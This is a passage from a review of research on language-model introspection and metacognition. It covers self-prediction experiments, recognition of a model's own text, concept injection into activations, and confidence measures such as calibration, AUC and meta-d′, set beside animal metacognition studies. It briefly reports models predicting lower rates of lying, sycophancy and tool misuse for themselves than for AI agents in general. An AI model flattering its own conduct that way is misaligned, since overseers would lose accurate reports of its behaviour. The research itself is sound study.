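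This can happen even when related models have different overall scores. In this sample, models from the same provider differ about as much in overall score as models from different providers, because each provider contributed models of several sizes or generations. But models from the same provider may still share a profile, such as caution about claiming to know things, because their training was similar. A discriminant check depends on these profiles, since it measures what is left after accounting for general ability.

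Desai and colleagues account for the resemblance within families by resampling whole families. They repeatedly draw families at random from their 31, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the correlations each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. This would barely work with only five providers, because an average draw would contain three or four different ones.

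Adding more sizes of the same models wouldn't help much. It would be better to run two awareness benchmarks, in different formats, on the 53 models whose scores Desai and colleagues have released. They suggest subtracting from each benchmark the scores that the first principal component predicts. Correlating the remainders then gives a partial correlation. If two awareness benchmarks correlated at .70 with each other and at .80 with general ability, the partial correlation would be only about .17, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with 31 families.

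## Language models tested on their own text and behaviour

A model can correctly answer a benchmark question about whether it needs three meals a day without knowing anything specific to itself, because no language model does. Other tests cover facts that differ between models, such as which of two passages a model wrote or how it would reply to a certain prompt.

A model can still answer these questions correctly from general knowledge. A person who says "I sometimes put off boring tasks" is probably right, but would be right about nearly anyone. A model may predict that it would sometimes give in when a user disputes a correct answer, simply because its training text describes chatbots doing this. Researchers can test for this by giving a second model the same evidence and asking it about the first. If the second model does just as well, the first model's score is no evidence of privileged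 access, knowledge of oneself that an observer with the same outside evidence would lack.

### Two models predicting each other

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Looking Inward* on models that are now well out of date. They asked each model about its reply to a hypothetical prompt. For example, they asked for the second character of the response it would give to "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the model would reply with an even number or choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

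Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. They also did the reverse, training both models on GPT-4o's behavior. They tested all the predictions on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy in predicting Llama | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
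|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Running the test in both directions controls for general ability. If GPT-4o were simply the better predictor, it would have beaten Llama at predicting both models, and if Llama were simply more predictable, both models would have predicted it more accurately than they predicted GPT-4o. Averaged over the two directions, self-prediction was about 15 percentage points more accurate than prediction by the other model. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

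In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%.

The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on some tasks. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict a feature of a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

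Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by internally working out its reply and then reading off the second character. This would explain the failures, because a model can't work out a whole story before producing its first word. But a model could do this without representing the reply as its own. It might give the same "u" if asked for the second letter of the best next word, with no mention of "you". Asking both versions of the question would show whether the reference to the model itself matters.

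### Near copies as a control

GPT-4o differs from Llama in its training data and much else, so it may have been a poor stand-in for an outside observer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. Its own reactions therefore predict its behavior well, and would predict a close copy's behavior nearly as well. A fairer test compares how well a model's answers match its own behavior with how well they match the copy's.

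Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models for introspection, using pairs of sentences with one small difference that made one of them ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference directly, by calculating how much more probability it assigned to one sentence than the other, and through prompts, such as asking which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near copy. The nearest copies were versions of the same model that had started training from different random values.

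The researchers found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, no model's prompted answers correlated above .25 with its own probabilities. The answers correlated about as well with the probabilities of near copies, and only about .03 less with those of unrelated models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result. Some of its texts were random word sequences, which have no correct continuation. This mattered because two models that both know the right answer will agree whether or not either can introspect.

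These results don't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict their own behavior, and untrained models also did badly in the earlier study. But they show that the earlier study needed to compare models more alike than Llama and GPT-4o. Song and colleagues' study is also limited, because the only models with versions from different random starts belonged to one family, OLMo 2, and were small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). An obvious next step would be to train two such versions on each other's behavior, as Binder and colleagues did with Llama and GPT-4o.

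Researchers also disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition that doesn't require it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. The models were no better at this than at estimating the temperature of other models. A model that infers a high temperature from its own erratic text may well be right, but anyone else who read the text could make the same inference.

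### Predicting tendencies

Asking a model to predict the second letter of its next reply has little practical use, because it is easier to run the model and look. It would be more useful if a model could report how often it lies or breaks rules, especially in situations that are expensive to test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examines whether models can do this.

The researchers used nine evaluations of behavior, covering sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other topics, to test nine models from six companies. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and each was run with and without reasoning. Each evaluation contained many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject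 when a user objected. Models then predicted these rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measurements across conditions.

To separate specific from generic self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about. In one version they asked what "you" would do, and in the other what "capable AI agents in general" would do. They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour.

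| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | .04 | .24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | .10 | .35 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions, but asking about the model itself didn't. The average of the other models' measured behavior did better than any of these, with a correlation of .53. When Blandfort and Pawar showed each model how it had behaved in other conditions, its predictions correlated at .19 with its behavior. An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) with the same record did better, with a correlation of .28.

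The .35 in the last row overstates how well any one model predicts another's behaviour, because it comes from averaged predictions and averaging removes noise. If ten predictions each correlate at .25 with a model's behaviour and at .45 with one another, their average will correlate at about .35 with that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer, one-to-one comparison, in which a model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behaviour and at .25 with that of other models, a difference of only .02.

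A result like this could also arise if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing specific to each model to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to the model. The share was only about 4% on a test of academic knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, but as high as 97% on tests of whether agents follow a policy during long tasks. On the two policy tests, models that saw the exact questions predicted their own behaviour with correlations of .11 and .22, against −.09 and .02 when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers did about as well, at .24 and .21, so the improvement may not reflect self-knowledge.

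The models may still have a little specific knowledge of themselves. After the researchers removed everything that other models' behavior could predict, the self-predictions based on exact questions still correlated with behavior at .12 (95% confidence interval .05 to .20). The researchers caution that this could come from a good general reading of the questions that the average of the other models missed.

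The one clear effect of asking about "you" appeared in the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. There, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger, more advanced models did not report on themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, although the data are compatible with a modest improvement.

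Binder and colleagues' positive result and this mostly negative one may both be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute its reply to a single prompt while it reads the question, but never computes how often it lies across hundreds of situations, so it has no such rate to report. When they trained four models on their own behavioral records, the models got better at the kind of prediction they had practiced, with no broad improvement elsewhere. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before training.

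### Recognizing one's own writing

A closer equivalent of the mirror test is to test whether a model recognizes text it wrote. Researchers either show the model two texts and ask which one it wrote, or show it one text and ask whether the text is its own. The model usually has no record of writing the text, so it has to judge by style.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a small chat model could recognise its own summaries and similar short texts. When shown pairs of texts, the model could tell its own from those of people and, on most of the datasets, from those of other models. But its texts were often longer, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human writing, but it lost most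 or all of its ability to tell it from that of other chat models. When shown one text at a time, it separated its own from human ones with 57%, 61% and 66% accuracy on three datasets, and did no better than chance on a fourth.

The result that held up, the model's ability to reject human text, is the one that general knowledge explains most easily. A model that knows how chatbots write can do this without knowing anything about its own style. Ackerman and Panickssery argue for genuine self-recognition because the base version of the same model performed at chance. But chat training exposes a model to the general style of AI assistants as well as to its own, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

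Matching texts for length may also exclude some real self-knowledge from the test, since a model's knowledge that it tends to write at length is knowledge about itself. Both versions of the model detected the difference in length, but the chat model correctly attributed the longer texts to itself, while the base model attributed the shorter ones to itself.

A model could also pass the test through familiarity, by picking the text it finds more predictable without recognising who wrote it. It can calculate how predictable each word of a text is, and its own texts will often be more predictable to it than texts by others. Ackerman and Panickssery's model doesn't seem to have done this. Its choices correlated at no more than .16 with predictability, and in most comparisons it would have done better by relying on predictability. Predictability can also point to the wrong text. *LLM Self-Recognition*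 (2026) reports that one small model, Ministral 3 8B, tended to find human-written news summaries more predictable than its own when it couldn't see the prompt.

Larger models may have a stronger sense of familiarity with their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that five chat models were all more certain about the next word when processing their own text than any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A model might process its own text differently and still be unable to use that difference when asked who wrote it.

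### Ten models and a thousand texts

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used other models' writing as the comparison throughout. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read all the texts and tried to pick the author of each from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. Longer texts didn't help, and neither did telling the models beforehand that the author was one of the ten.

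When guessing who wrote the longer texts, the tested models chose GPT or Claude models 97.7% of the time, though these had written only 40% of the texts. In their visible reasoning, the tested models often associated good writing with these well-known families. This association probably explains the errors, since Bai and colleagues didn't match the texts for quality, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

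Nine of the ten models correctly named their own family every time they were asked "Who are you?". The tenth, GLM, called itself Claude half the time. So two apparent tests of self-knowledge, giving one's name and recognizing one's writing, do not converge here. Companies can train a model to give its name, and the model can answer without knowing how it writes.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written each text. Average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, while a model that always said no would score 90%. They treat this as a failure, but accuracy below 90% is weak evidence of one. A model that said it had written 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others would have some ability to recognize its writing, but its accuracy would be only .1 × .6 + .9 × .7, or 69%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on its own texts and on other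 texts, would be 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The near-chance results in picking an author from the list are better evidence that these models couldn't recognize their own writing.

### Matching for quality and style

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They presented several kinds of text, in pairs and singly, and asked models which text was their own and, in almost the same words, which was better. In the paired format, the rates at which models recognized and preferred their own text shared between 61% and 89% of their variance, depending on the kind of text. A model that picks the better text as its own will seem to recognize itself when compared with a weaker model, but will score below chance when compared with a stronger one.

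To control for text quality, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to estimate how each model would do against a rival with an equal rating. With pairs of texts, 21 of 23 evaluators scored above chance, 17 of them clearly. With single texts, 19 of 23 did, all of them clearly. So quality doesn't seem to explain all of the recognition. However, two models with equal ratings may still write texts of different quality on a given topic, and the researchers didn't control for length or correctness. Any of these differences could explain some of the remaining recognition.

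Computer code allows a stricter control, because researchers can remove much of the style without changing what a program does. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed models pairs of short Python programs. GPT-5 picked its own program 82% of the time when the other program was by Grok 4 Fast, while DeepSeek-V3 picked its own only 31% of the time when the other was by GPT-5. GPT-5 writes long programs with a lot of explanatory text, and DeepSeek-V3 writes short ones. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at .93 with how often its own program was longer.

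Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out the comments and other documentation and replaced variable names with neutral ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 45% and DeepSeek's rose to 57%, neither reliably different from chance. Of 12 results they re-tested on stripped code, ten were compatible with guessing and the other two tracked the differences in length that remained. The samples were small enough that some of these models could still have a modest ability.

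The researchers trained a simple classifier that could still pick out GPT-5's stripped programs 93–96% of the time. The programs therefore contained information that identified them as GPT-5's, but GPT-5 didn't use it when asked which program was its own.

With single programs, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. Only two of the 15 results, both from Grok, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In 1,668 attempts, GPT-5 never labelled a program as its own, so raw accuracy would have mostly measured its bias against that label.

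One experiment shows how a model can use general beliefs about other models instead of recognising their work. Researchers told GPT-5.3-Codex that one program was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Claude's. It was right only 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually chose the program with documentation, which would have been a good rule for Claude Haiku 4.5 but was a bad one for Opus. It may have had a stereotype of Claude's style, or it may have attributed the more polished program to the model it considered stronger. When such a belief happens to fit the model being tested, the result will look like self-recognition.

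Models can also learn to claim almost any style as their own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify texts by another model, Qwen, as its own. When it later ranked models' answers, it placed Qwen's more than one rank higher on average than before. When trained on its own texts instead, it ranked those higher. Scores after such training are therefore hard to interpret, much like a pigeon's success on the mark test after it has learned to peck at dots.

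### Preferring one's own text

Some researchers treat a model's preference for its own answers as a sign that it recognizes them. Other models might prefer the same answers, however, so the preference alone doesn't establish self-recognition. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares each model acting as a judge with other models of similar ability. On one set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference. On MMLU, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

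*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models did not detectably prefer their own text to that of other models. It also cites a study by Yang and others in which 20 models judged pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favored their own texts and nine favored the other model's. Preference therefore seems a poor substitute for testing recognition directly.

### Detecting an injected concept

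All of these tests compare a model's reports with something it wrote or did, which an outsider can also study. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead altered models' internal states and asked the models whether they noticed. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the experiments.

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a passage in capital letters and subtracted those for a control passage, which left a pattern that roughly represented "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. With the injection at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it and named the concept about 20% of the time.

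A model could report an injected thought just because the question suggests one, so Lindsey included trials with no injection. It could also infer the concept from its own words, for instance if the injection made it start writing about shouting. He therefore looked for cases where the model reported an injection before its output could have revealed the concept.

A third worry is that the injection might directly make the model output the word. If a model has to complete the sentence "I am thinking about" while researchers boost its representation of love, it may output "love" without detecting the injection. Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, so it had to do more than name the concept. He regards this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, which researchers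 can check by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

This design has a built-in comparison with an outside observer. Someone who saw only the conversation could not tell that an injection had happened until the model's words revealed it, so if the model reliably reported injections before then, that would be good evidence of privileged access.

Lindsey used the same method to study how a model judges whether it meant to write something. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. By default, the model described the word as accidental. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The word was the same both times, so style can't explain the difference. The model seems to have relied on its earlier internal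 state, at least some of the time.

Later work has examined what the models detect. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald followed up Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), whose title suggests that a model can notice a disturbance without having access to its content. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Fornasiere and others that, according to its title, found that models recognize random noise applied to their activations. Noise has no content to name, so a model would only need to sense that something is wrong to recognize it. If detection works this way, researchers need to score noticing an injection separately from naming it, and to compare the names a model gives with those it would guess without an injection.

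## Confidence reports and the accuracy behind them

A person who answers a quiz question can usually say how sure she is. Unlike the answer, her confidence is partly about herself, because somebody else could give the same answer and have no idea whether it was right. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition, and Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, treats it as a basic component of self-awareness.

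Confidence is easier to score than most kinds of self-knowledge, because researchers can check each answer against a key. But the scores can depend heavily on how often the subject is right. In AwarenessBench's test of whether a model knows its own limits, for example, an accurate model could score well by always claiming to know the answer.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

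$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and .50 means chance performance.

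A model can score well on one measure of confidence and poorly on another. For example, a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero. But its AUC is .50 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to decide which answers to double-check.

Model B says 80% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, and is right exactly that often. With 100 questions, its results look like this:

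| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 |

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 × 30 = 1,200 of these pairs, and the two tie in 1,000. The AUC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about .71. Model B also has no calibration error. It is right only 60% of the time, far less often than Model A, but its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

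The AUC does not measure how high the confidence is. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUC, even if most of its answers were wrong.

Model B's .71 might also come from something other than self-knowledge. Suppose the questions it answered with 80% confidence were all on geography and the others were all on chemistry. Anyone who had seen its past scores in both subjects could have assigned the same percentages without knowing anything about how it reached a particular answer.

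### Taking task performance out

*The future of metacognition research* notes that the AUC depends on how well a person performs the task, but not on whether she tends to give high or low ratings. It traces the measure to signal detection theory, which also explains this dependence on performance.

Suppose someone judges whether a screen contains more X's or more O's. In signal detection theory, each screen gives her a noisy impression somewhere on a line from "more X's" to "more O's". The distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of screen, measured in units of the noise, is called d′. A higher d′ means better performance. If she monitors herself perfectly, her confidence depends only on how far the impression falls from the midpoint.

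With a d′ of 1, this ideal self-monitor is right 69% of the time and her AUC is about .66. With a d′ of 2, she is right 84% of the time and her AUC is about .80. Her self-monitoring is equally good in both cases, so the increase in AUC comes entirely from an easier task or better eyesight.

Meta-d′ is meant to put confidence on the same scale as performance. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* describes it as the d′ that an observer with optimal metacognition would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives a ratio that should reflect self-monitoring alone. If someone's d′ is 2 but their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would at a d′ of 1, the ratio is .5.

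*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using existing data from people making two-choice visual judgments. Three of the data sets, with 970 people in total, included easier and harder versions of the task. A good measure should give about the same score on both versions.

| Measure | Change from the hardest to the easiest task, in standard deviations |
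|---|---|
| AUC | 2.29 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 |
| Meta-d′ divided by d′ | −0.18 |
| Meta-uncertainty, from a model of how people form confidence | 0.06 |

Meta-d′ by itself depends on task performance as much as the AUC does. Dividing it by d′ removes most of this dependence but overcorrects slightly, and subtracting d′ overcorrects more. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that the ratio depends on performance much less than the difference does. Meta-uncertainty seems to depend on performance least, but it was also the noisiest measure, and noise makes any effect look smaller when measured in standard deviations.

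The ratio, however, has low reliability. When Rahnev compared the same people's scores on different days, its reliability was only .42, even with 400 trials a day. Given the correction for unreliability, we would expect it to correlate at no more than about .50 with another test whose reliability was .60, even if both measured exactly the same thing. The AUC and other uncorrected measures were more reliable, but perhaps only because task performance itself is stable from day to day. The ratio also becomes unstable on hard tasks, because calculating it then involves dividing by a number close to zero.

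Rahnev calls all 17 measures valid because their scores fell when he corrupted the data by lowering confidence on a few correct trials and raising it on a few wrong ones. The drop shows that the measures respond to the link between confidence and accuracy, but not where that link comes from. A person who rated her confidence by how blurred the screen looked could score well on all of them.

### Monkeys that could decline a test

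Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers let them skip trials. In a 1995 study, a dolphin had to tell a tone of 2,100 Hz from lower tones, and could press a third paddle to skip to an easy trial. It used this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, which were the hardest. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, points out that the dolphin could have learned that tones in that range seldom brought a reward. It would then have been responding to the tone rather than to its own uncertainty.

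Hampton designed a 2001 experiment on rhesus monkeys to exclude this kind of explanation. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, could take or decline a memory test. It got a favorite food if it took the test and picked out the picture it had seen, and a less desirable food whenever it declined. On some trials it had to take the test.

Suppose a monkey choosing among four pictures remembers the right one 60% of the time and otherwise guesses. On tests it has to take, it will be right 70% of the time (.60 + .40 × .25). When it can decline tests, it will be right on every test it accepts if it declines whenever it has forgotten, but still on only 70% if it declines at random. The real monkeys did better on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take. This comparison largely controls for general ability, because a monkey with an excellent memory would do well on both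 kinds of test.

The monkeys could still have used some external cue, and Hampton describes several controls for this:

- The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys couldn't learn to avoid particular ones.
- They had to decide before the test appeared, so they couldn't go by their own hesitation over the answers, and the urge to pick an answer couldn't compete with the urge to decline.
- On some trials the researchers showed no picture at all, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test.
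- When the researchers changed the delay, the monkeys declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

The remaining possibility was that the monkeys noticed, for example, whether they were in an alert posture, and declined the test when they weren't. This would explain the trials with no picture only if the picture itself triggered the alert state.

Jonathon Crystal, who ran a similar experiment on rats, raises a different objection in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019). He describes a simple model in which the memory of a picture fades over time, while the option to decline has a small, constant attraction because it always brings food. The animal makes whichever response is stronger. It therefore declines when the memory is faint or missing, so the model predicts Hampton's results, including those from tests with new delays and tests with no picture.

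This objection no longer involves external cues, because even in this model the monkey uses the strength of its own memory, which an observer cannot see. The disagreement is about whether declining because a memory is weak requires knowing that it is weak. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe this as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

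They report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the primate results, though Crystal argues that asserting a consensus won't settle the matter. Better evidence comes from monkeys with an impaired region of the prefrontal cortex, whose judgments about their memory or perception, according to Subias and colleagues, no longer matched the memory or perception itself. If a weak memory led directly to declining, the judgments should still have matched. But the impairment might also have changed how attractive the monkeys found the safe option, which would produce a similar result.

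In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025) also controlled task performance directly, by setting a separate delay for each monkey. They lengthened the delay by four seconds after any session with more than 70% correct and shortened it by two after any session below 45%, until accuracy fell within that range. This reduces the chance that a monkey will seem better at judging its memory just because it finds the task easier.

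### Delegating a question

Ackerman adapted the option to decline for language models because a model can produce convincing reports about itself using its training text. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many correct answers as possible as a team. The model has already seen how often the teammate was right on similar questions. A model that can tell when it doesn't know an answer should pass that question to the teammate.

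He tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The tested models answered 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. He had also asked each model the same questions outside the game, so he knew which ones it got wrong.

A model could succeed by noticing that a question looks hard, as the dolphin may have done with its tones. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, its length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

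With surface features held constant, many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between being right and choosing to answer was .3.

Accuracy is a crude measure of a model's confidence, since a model may guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Ackerman also used the probabilities that some models assign to each answer option. These separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between .50 and .75. The partial correlation between a model's decisions and how evenly it had spread its probability over the options reached nearly .5 for the best model. This suggests that some models use an internal signal of uncertainty, although that signal doesn't predict accuracy very well.

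The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with better performance. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate. This is a motivation problem like those in animal tests, since a model can correctly estimate that it is likely to be wrong and still answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better teammate would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

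A model might also delegate without monitoring itself, because the option to delegate competes with the possible answers. Ackerman ran a version in which the model had to output only its decision whether to answer or delegate, and models could still succeed. This is similar to making a monkey choose before it sees the test, except that the model could already see the question.

His controls mostly concern what people find hard. Some questions that people find easy may be hard for language models in general, and a model could have learned this from its training text. A comparison with another model would help here, as in the studies of self-prediction. It could test whether the other model's results on the same questions predict the first model's decisions equally well.

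### A second chance at the same question

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before. A message tells it that its answer was wrong, without showing the answer, and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid it. In a control version, the message says only that the earlier answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. The control measures how often the answer changes when the model hasn't been told it was wrong.

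Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. They could have done this by picking at random, choosing implausible answers or making their choices noisier, so Ackerman checked for each strategy in the 12 model versions that returned probabilities. A model that picked at random would be right only by chance on questions it had previously got wrong, and one that chose implausible answers wouldn't favor its original second choice. A noisier model would spread its probability more evenly across the options. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

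Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, although a person who could tell what she would have said should find it easiest to avoid an answer she was sure of.

The pattern of success across models differed between the two games. Ackerman takes this to mean that judging one's confidence and anticipating one's answer are separate skills. That is plausible, but a reluctance to delegate lowers a model's score only in the Delegate Game, so OpenAI's models could have had both skills and shown only one.

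### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) proposed checking whether a model's confidence reports contain any information before interpreting them. Some personality questionnaires include validity scales, which flag people who answer carelessly or try to make a certain impression. Cacioli built similar scales for language models and applied them to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 524 questions. After answering each question, the model said whether it would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on being right.

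| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers it bets on |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of right answers it withdraws |
| RBS | How much more often it withdraws right answers than wrong ones |
| TRIN | Share of its more common response, keeping or withdrawing |

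Two dimensions accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the six indices. One mostly concerns withdrawing too much and the other keeping too much. Cacioli sees the same structure in the clinical scales and takes this as support for applying those scales to language models.

However, much of this structure follows from the definitions. A model withdraws a share 1 − L of its wrong answers, so

$$\text{RBS}=\text{Fp}-(1-L)=\text{Fp}+L-1$$

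TRIN can also be calculated from L, Fp and how often the model is right. The other two indices are close to duplicates, since F correlates at .99 with Fp and K at .82 with L. Almost any set of models would therefore produce about two dimensions.

Cacioli presents these high correlations as convergent validity. In Campbell and Fiske's terms they are closer to reliability, because keeping and betting are both yes-or-no responses to the same answer. Another part of the study used a method that differed more: models chose before responding whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. In that part, 12 of the 20 models had a validity profile that didn't match their profile on the other questions.

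The discriminant evidence is also weak. L's correlation with accuracy (.36) was not significant, but with 20 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.10 to .69, so the scale could be nearly independent of ability or largely reflect it. Among Anthropic's three models, the least accurate, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the best at withdrawing its mistakes, while among OpenAI's three, monitoring improved with size. Cacioli also cites one of his earlier studies, which separated metacognitive efficiency from task performance and found that the rankings reversed.

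DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a reasoning version of Qwen 80B failed the screen. Keeping an answer correlated with being right at an average of .18 among the 16 models that passed and −.20 among the four that failed. Cacioli calls this comparison the central test and says the correlation isn't algebraically tied to the indices, but part of the difference was guaranteed. Three of the four models failed for withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones, which necessarily makes the correlation negative.

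In the strangest case, DeepSeek-R1 reportedly withdrew 94.6% of its right answers and only about 8% of its wrong ones, while betting on nearly all of them. Scored as usual, its decisions to keep or withdraw answers have an AUC of about .07. With the two labels swapped, the AUC would be .93, the best in the study by a wide margin. The model may have misunderstood the instructions, or its responses may have been recorded incorrectly. Either way, its decisions strongly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so it is odd to group them with uninformative decisions.

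By the same calculation, Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of about .66 and Opus 4.6 about .55. But the paper's figures for individual models need checking. Its counts for Haiku include no withdrawals, which contradicts its other results, and its counts for DeepSeek-R1 cover only 248 of the 524 questions.

The screen can also pass a model whose confidence contains no information. Cacioli tested it on simulated models, and one that kept 80% of its answers at random passed. Such a model avoids the extremes that the screen detects, and only the correlation between keeping an answer and being right would reveal the problem.

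Cacioli describes the method as a screen for informative confidence, whether that comes from introspection, patterns learned in training or something else, and he doesn't claim that the models that passed can introspect. To tell these sources apart, a researcher could ask another model which of Haiku's answers to keep and see whether it also reaches an AUC of .66.

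## Questionnaires given to language models

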